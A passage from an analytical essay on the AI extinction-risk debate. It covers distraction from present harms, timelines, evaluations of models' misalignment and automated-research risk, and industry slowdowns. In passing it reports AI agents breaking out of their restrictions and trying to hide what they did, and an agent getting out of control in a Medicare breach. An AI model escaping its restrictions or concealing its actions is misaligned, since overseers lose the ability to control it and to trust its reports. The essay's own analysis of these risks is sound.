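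The best reply open to Lazar, Howard and Narayanan is that delaying work on present harms is certain to hurt people. If a faulty system wrongly cuts off someone's benefits this year, that person suffers this year, whatever happens in 2040. Since effort is limited, it should go where more effort would do the most good, which may not be where the stakes are highest. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) similarly argues that researchers with shrinking resources should deal with the more urgent harms first.

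Suppose again that the yearly chance of extinction is 1 in 80,000, and that a research grant would remove 1% of that risk. The grant would save 1,000 expected lives a year. If spending the same money on present harms would save 2,000, the money should go there, even though far more is at stake in extinction. If the grant would instead remove 5% of the risk, it would save 5,000 expected lives a year, and the money should go to extinction research.

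Nobody can estimate the effect of such a grant precisely enough to tell these two cases apart. So the rejoinder refutes anyone who ranks problems by their stakes alone, but it doesn't establish the essay's own ranking. The answer probably differs from person to person. A discrimination lawyer can do more about discrimination than about runaway AI, while someone who knows how to train neural networks may be able to do more about runaway AI.

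### How far off was runaway AI?

The second side of the essay's dilemma depends on the premise that runaway AI was far off and would need a scientific advance that nobody could predict. By late 2026 there was better evidence about whether this was true.

The most relevant evidence concerns AI that does AI research. If AI systems can do much of the work of building better ones, even an advance that no human can foresee may come sooner. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tries to measure how much of this work AI already does inside the company. In October, its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without human help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that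 involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that OpenAI described humans as "still central to AI development".

These are a company's estimates of its own agents, and the agents still fail at most tasks in both bands. Research also involves deciding which tasks are worth doing, and success rates on assigned tasks don't measure that. But the success rate doubled in seven months, which makes it hard to argue that the danger can safely wait.

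Outside reviewers have been more sceptical about Anthropic's models. In May, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, agreed with Anthropic that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research, but found the company's evidence inadequate. Among other things, Anthropic had relied on a small survey of its staff and had counted a missing answer as a no. In its next report, in August, the company raised its rating for the risk of misalignment (AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend) from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

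METR's best guess in October was that this risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do great damage, and less because of their training or the safeguards around them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from the company's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which they describe as relatively lightweight. In November METR published a more thorough review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again found the risk of catastrophe low for models as of July, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Outsiders can't fully check this judgement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in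 its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

METR found that the best models still posed little risk of catastrophe more than three years after the Statement, which gives the essay some support. But if the models are safe mainly because they lack the ability to cause a catastrophe, they will stay safe only until they gain that ability.

Forecasts of when that will be vary widely. Bensinger and his co-authors, most of them from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superhuman AI for many years, wrote in August 2025 that they couldn't comfortably rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates for AI that outperforms all but the best professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.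 Assuming this happens this century, the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) expected it in 2047, and the median expert slightly later. But an AI system could be dangerous long before it is good at every desk job. And 2047 is only 21 years away, so if the defences take 20 years to develop, they would be ready only a year before then.

Narayanan has partly changed his mind. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), he and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI resembles electricity more than a new species, and that its effects on society will unfold over decades. In "The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents" (2026), they concede that they paid too little attention to the dangers that arise while companies are developing and testing a model. They also admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated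 how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as hacking.

They now see an "urgent need" for measures to prevent AI agents from escaping control. They would spend additional money on control (restricting and monitoring what agents can do) before alignment (giving agents the right aims). But they reject the assumption that a rogue agent is bound to be catastrophic, and they want society to build defences against specific dangers such as cyberattacks and engineered diseases.

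Kapoor and Narayanan also point out that the agents that broke out of their restrictions in 2026 were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done. This is what we would expect if Brooks is right. But clumsy agents are a useful warning only if enough time passes before competent ones appear, and if companies use that time.

The first half of the premise looks weaker than it did in 2023, and the second half is almost impossible to test. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan never described the scientific advance they had in mind, so nobody can tell whether it has already happened.

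### What the leaders did in 2026

By September 2026 some industry leaders' positions clearly matched the first horn of the dilemma. Franzen reports that Amodei, who had signed the Statement, wrote that AI could take over the entire internet in six to twelve months. Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and two other signatories, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, backed him. At about the same time, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI had also just published an account of how it was using AI to speed up its research.

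None of them shut down a data centre. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some training to improve safety. In his 30 November post proposing legislation, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, while smaller-scale research continued. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

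On this estimate, the world gains about a day for every two or three weeks that Anthropic waits. That supports the coordination reply, because it suggests one company can't gain much time by pausing alone. It also means the pause falls far short of what Lazar, Howard and Narayanan said such a belief would require. A joint slowdown would presumably gain more time. Amodei wants one, with outside testing and government powers to enforce it, but he opposes a general pause. In the second table, a joint stop is the best outcome for both companies, so either he fears extinction less than that table supposes, or he thinks slower development would make the risk small enough to accept.

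## Does concern about extinction take effort away from present harms?

When critics objected that the Statement on AI Risk would crowd out other problems, Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, replied that societies can manage several risks at once, calling it a matter of "yes/and", not "either/or". Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press reported his view that society can manage the "urgent, ongoing harms" of AI products while it starts addressing possible catastrophes. Stuart Russell told ABC News more bluntly that the idea of having to choose was "actually poisonous".

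Others thought concern about extinction was already taking effort away from present harms. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, argued in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning* that talk of hypothetical risks distracts the public and regulators from "the concrete harms of AI today". Both sides were making factual claims, but neither had much evidence in the summer of 2023.

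### Three measures for both kinds of harm

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) asserted that the two concerns were compatible. About a week after the Statement, it also endorsed three existing proposals, which it set out in the one-page *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms*.

The first would make developers legally liable for the harm their systems do, so they couldn't use a standard disclaimer to pass all responsibility to smaller companies that build on their models. Under the second, regulators would scrutinise a model throughout its development, including its training data, and not only once it is in use. This could catch bias and unpaid use of copyrighted work, and CAIS hoped it would also help prevent systems from learning the wrong goals. The third, from the European Union's draft AI Act, would ensure that a person can override an automated decision. That would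 help someone refused a loan by a faulty system, and might also let people notice a dangerous system and switch it off.

Liability and human override probably do more to reduce present harms than to prevent extinction. The threat of damages deters a company only up to the amount it can pay, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue. A right to override an AI system is also of little use if the system can deceive the person who holds that right. Scrutiny during development looks more useful against extinction, because a regulator could act before a dangerous model exists. The three measures would therefore help with both problems, but a government that adopted them all would still need to do more about rogue AI.

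### Finite attention

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues made the most careful case against "yes/and" in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a July 2023 essay for *Noema* magazine. The group, three AI researchers in Montreal and a vice president at Google, pointed out that governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can't consider every risk, and funding follows whatever society calls a priority. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so a single topic can take over a debate.

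Richards later described how this might happen to a politician who hears a long list of AI risks. The politician will remember only a few, and extinction is bound to be one of them, perhaps in place of a warning about biased models in mortgage decisions. Richards would have supported a statement that merely asked researchers to consider extinction, but he objected to making the risk a global priority.

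Richards and colleagues also claim that putting extinction first may make known harms harder to deal with, but that putting known harms first doesn't make extinction harder to prevent. This doesn't follow from finite attention, because a legislator who spends the session on facial recognition can't spend it on rogue AI either. They need a further premise, that work on present harms reduces extinction risk while work on extinction does little for present harms. They support the first half by arguing that a rogue system would have to get past many points where people could stop it, and that existing work on manipulation and military AI guards some of them. But they weaken the second half by granting that some research on extinction, such as work on detecting manipulative behaviour, would bring benefits soon.

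The priority claim may be true even if the distraction claim is false. Suppose, with invented figures, that society devotes 100 units of effort to AI risks, with 80 going to present harms and 20 to extinction. After a year of headlines about extinction, it devotes 200 units, with 120 going to present harms and 80 to extinction. Present harms have gained 40 units, so concern about extinction hasn't obviously taken effort away from them. Someone who thinks present harms should come first can still object that 60 of the 100 new units went to extinction.

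But the same figures don't refute the distraction claim, because the figure for present harms might have reached 150 if nobody had mentioned extinction. Testing the claim requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise, which an experiment can do for individual people.

### What headlines do to people's worries

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards.

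In each study, participants in three treatment groups read five headlines with short lead texts. One group read about existential threats, one about immediate harms, and one about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm is within ten years, and how great its impact would be.

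The table shows how the extinction headlines changed these ratings. The adjusted P-value is roughly the probability of seeing a change at least this large if the headlines made no difference, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
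| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made AI seem more capable of existential harm. In Study 1 they also made it seem more capable of immediate harm, the opposite of what distraction would do. Participants in Study 3 thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, regardless of what they had read.

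The fall of 0.42 in Study 2 is hard to dismiss because it only just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. If the fall were real, it would mean that reading about extinction made people see bias or misinformation as less serious. Study 3 found no such fall, and it deserves more weight because it was larger and had each participant rate every statement instead of one chosen at random. But Study 3 included no Britons, so it can't rule out an effect confined to Britain.

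The experiments also can't show what happens to money, staff or laws. A participant can rate one harm higher without rating another lower, but a minister with a fixed budget has to choose. Reading five headlines in one survey is a poor approximation of months of news coverage. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants about signing a petition and about AI policies, which comes closer to measuring effort, but their article concentrates on the ratings. Their results do count against the simplest version of the distraction claim, in which fear of one danger displaces fear of another. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far, though, in citing their work as proof that the claim "simply is not true".

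Extinction risk may not hold the public's attention well enough to distract it from present harms for long. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns built around existential risk have not kept people mobilised, and that concern rises more when people hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health.

### Searches, followers and grants

Late in 2023 a researcher in AI governance, who admitted to being closer to those worried about extinction, looked beyond surveys for signs that this worry was distracting from present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, and members of Congress had introduced bills on deepfakes and workers' rights. Britain's AI Safety Summit in November fits the distraction claim better. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to extinction,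 and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said existing international processes and national governments were better placed to handle present harms.

Funding for work on present harms showed no sign of falling. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. Foundations take months to make such decisions, though, so the later grant may reflect Ford's views from before the Statement. People who worked on present harms also gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before. Narayanan, who co-wrote the essay, was among those whose follower counts jumped at about the time extinction became news.

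The most ambitious part of the review used Google searches from January 2022 onwards. A rise in searches for "algorithmic bias" proves little by itself, because ChatGPT made people curious about AI in general. The reviewer therefore treated interest in each topic as the result of interest in extinction, interest in AI generally, and other influences, and assumed that these were independent of one another. An estimate of −0.3 means that when searches about extinction rise by one standard deviation (a measure of how much they usually vary), searches for the topic fall by 0.3 of their own standard deviation.

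For ten of the fourteen topics, the reviewer could not distinguish the effect from zero. The estimates were clearly positive for the linguist Emily Bender, a prominent critic of AI hype (0.4), and the Algorithmic Justice League (0.3). They were clearly negative for copyright (−0.3, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.4 to −0.1) and "AI ethics" (−0.1).

Copyright is a poor test, since most searches for it probably have nothing to do with AI. The figure for AI ethics is harder to dismiss, though it is small. Both figures assume independence, which is doubtful. If a big copyright lawsuit began in a week with little news about extinction, the coincidence could look like distraction in the model's estimates. The same kind of error could produce the positive estimates or hide a real effect. The reviewer accepted that the search data were weak evidence.

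### The Distraction Argument

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the full Distraction Argument as the claim that talk of existential risk causes hype, the dominance of technology executives, and a shift in companies' and politicians' attention towards future AI. They ask whether each effect exists, whether such talk caused it, and whether it would distract anybody.

They grant that investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but think ChatGPT is the simpler explanation for the rise. Executives were powerful in policy debates long before this one, and those in the tobacco and energy industries usually played down risks. Companies also talk about present harms. When Google's image generator produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures in early 2024, its chief executive called them "unacceptable" and Google took the feature offline. California Governor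 Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models.

They conclude that the claims behind the argument are "largely unsupported", although they allow for some distraction. That seems fair, but an unsupported claim may still be true. Their evidence on searches and grants comes from the 2023 review, so it isn't an independent test. The Californian example is also less reassuring than they suggest, because a bill takes up hearings and staff time even if the governor vetoes it, and this is the use of time that Richards and colleagues worry about.

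### Laws and definitions since 2023

A narrow definition of "AI safety" could also draw attention away from present harms. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) describes a scenario in which people use the term to mean only the prevention of catastrophes from future systems. Research on present harms then automatically loses priority, and experts on those harms have no place in political discussions of safety, even if nobody has decided that discrimination matters less. The definition has varied. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* contrasts the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which included protection from discrimination and bias as part of safety, with the bill that Newsom vetoed.

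Something similar happened in Britain in February 2025, when the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This is probably the best evidence for the distraction claim, because a public body that grew out of the 2023 debate explicitly set aside a present harm. But the institute continued to work on fraud and child sexual abuse, and the government justified the change by citing national security and crime more than extinction.

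The American evidence has changed too. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order, which had been the best example of a government addressing both kinds of harm. His administration objected that the order burdened innovation, which has little to do with whether concern about extinction is a distraction. New York's RAISE Act, which requires safety frameworks and incident reports from the largest developers, is a gain for people worried about catastrophe. It would support the distraction claim only if legislators would otherwise have used the time to pass a law on present harms.

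*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review from September 2026, still treats the question as contested. It cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms. It accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open the effect on funding, expertise and regulation. The older evidence may also be out of date, because it long predates the uproar in September 2026 over Evan Hubinger's estimate of the odds of extinction, which Axios describes in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

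It therefore remains unproven that effort has generally shifted away from present harms. It is more plausible that particular institutions have narrowed their work. Britain's is an example, whatever its motive.

### Institutions that serve both ends

Lazar and colleagues end their essay by proposing institutions that reduce existing risks and prepare society better for new ones. This is close to Hendrycks's "yes/and". Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others took the same position in *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* in October 2023, arguing that present and emerging risks often share mechanisms and solutions.

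Keeping autonomous AI out of the chain of command for nuclear weapons addresses both present harms and the risk of extinction. A flawed system could misread a radar signal today, and a rogue system could deliberately launch the weapons later. Richards and colleagues, who reject AI extinction as a global priority, expect everyone to agree on this measure.

The two aims conflict over the open release of AI models. Restricting who can download a powerful model makes sense if the goal is to stop an autonomous system from spreading beyond human control. But Richards and colleagues point out that the same restriction may get in the way of rules that promote transparency or prevent monopolies. Swoboda and colleagues mention the milder conflict that removing bias and abuse from training data may do nothing about rogue AI. A government with a larger budget could pay for both kinds of work, but it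 couldn't both restrict a model and leave it open. Jan Brauner and Alan Chan argued in TIME in August 2023 that the two kinds of risk have common root causes, but they acknowledged that the risks sometimes require different work.

Lazar has since tried to bring the two groups of researchers together. In "AI safety on whose terms?" (*Science*, 2023), he and the sociologist Alondra Nelson argued for a sociotechnical approach, which studies AI systems together with the people and institutions around them. That November he co-organised a meeting at Stanford between safety researchers and specialists in fairness and accountability (Stanford HAI, *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, 2024). According to the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, one of the hosts, he concluded that the best hope of setting goals such as safety was to combine deep technical work with an equally strong understanding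 of incentives and power.

The idea has support among people concerned about extinction. In *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, Curtis, Iyer and colleagues (2025) draw on Lazar and Nelson's article and find "significant overlap" in the outcomes the different groups want. One co-author is David Krueger, who first proposed the Statement.

The institutions the essay called for would presumably need the power to compel companies, which a research agenda doesn't have. The Medicare breach suggests one use for that power, since OpenAI didn't tell the Australian government until at least four weeks after recording the incident. A regulator entitled to prompt notice could have checked sooner whether the agent had exposed anyone's medical records, and given researchers an early account of how the agent got out of control.
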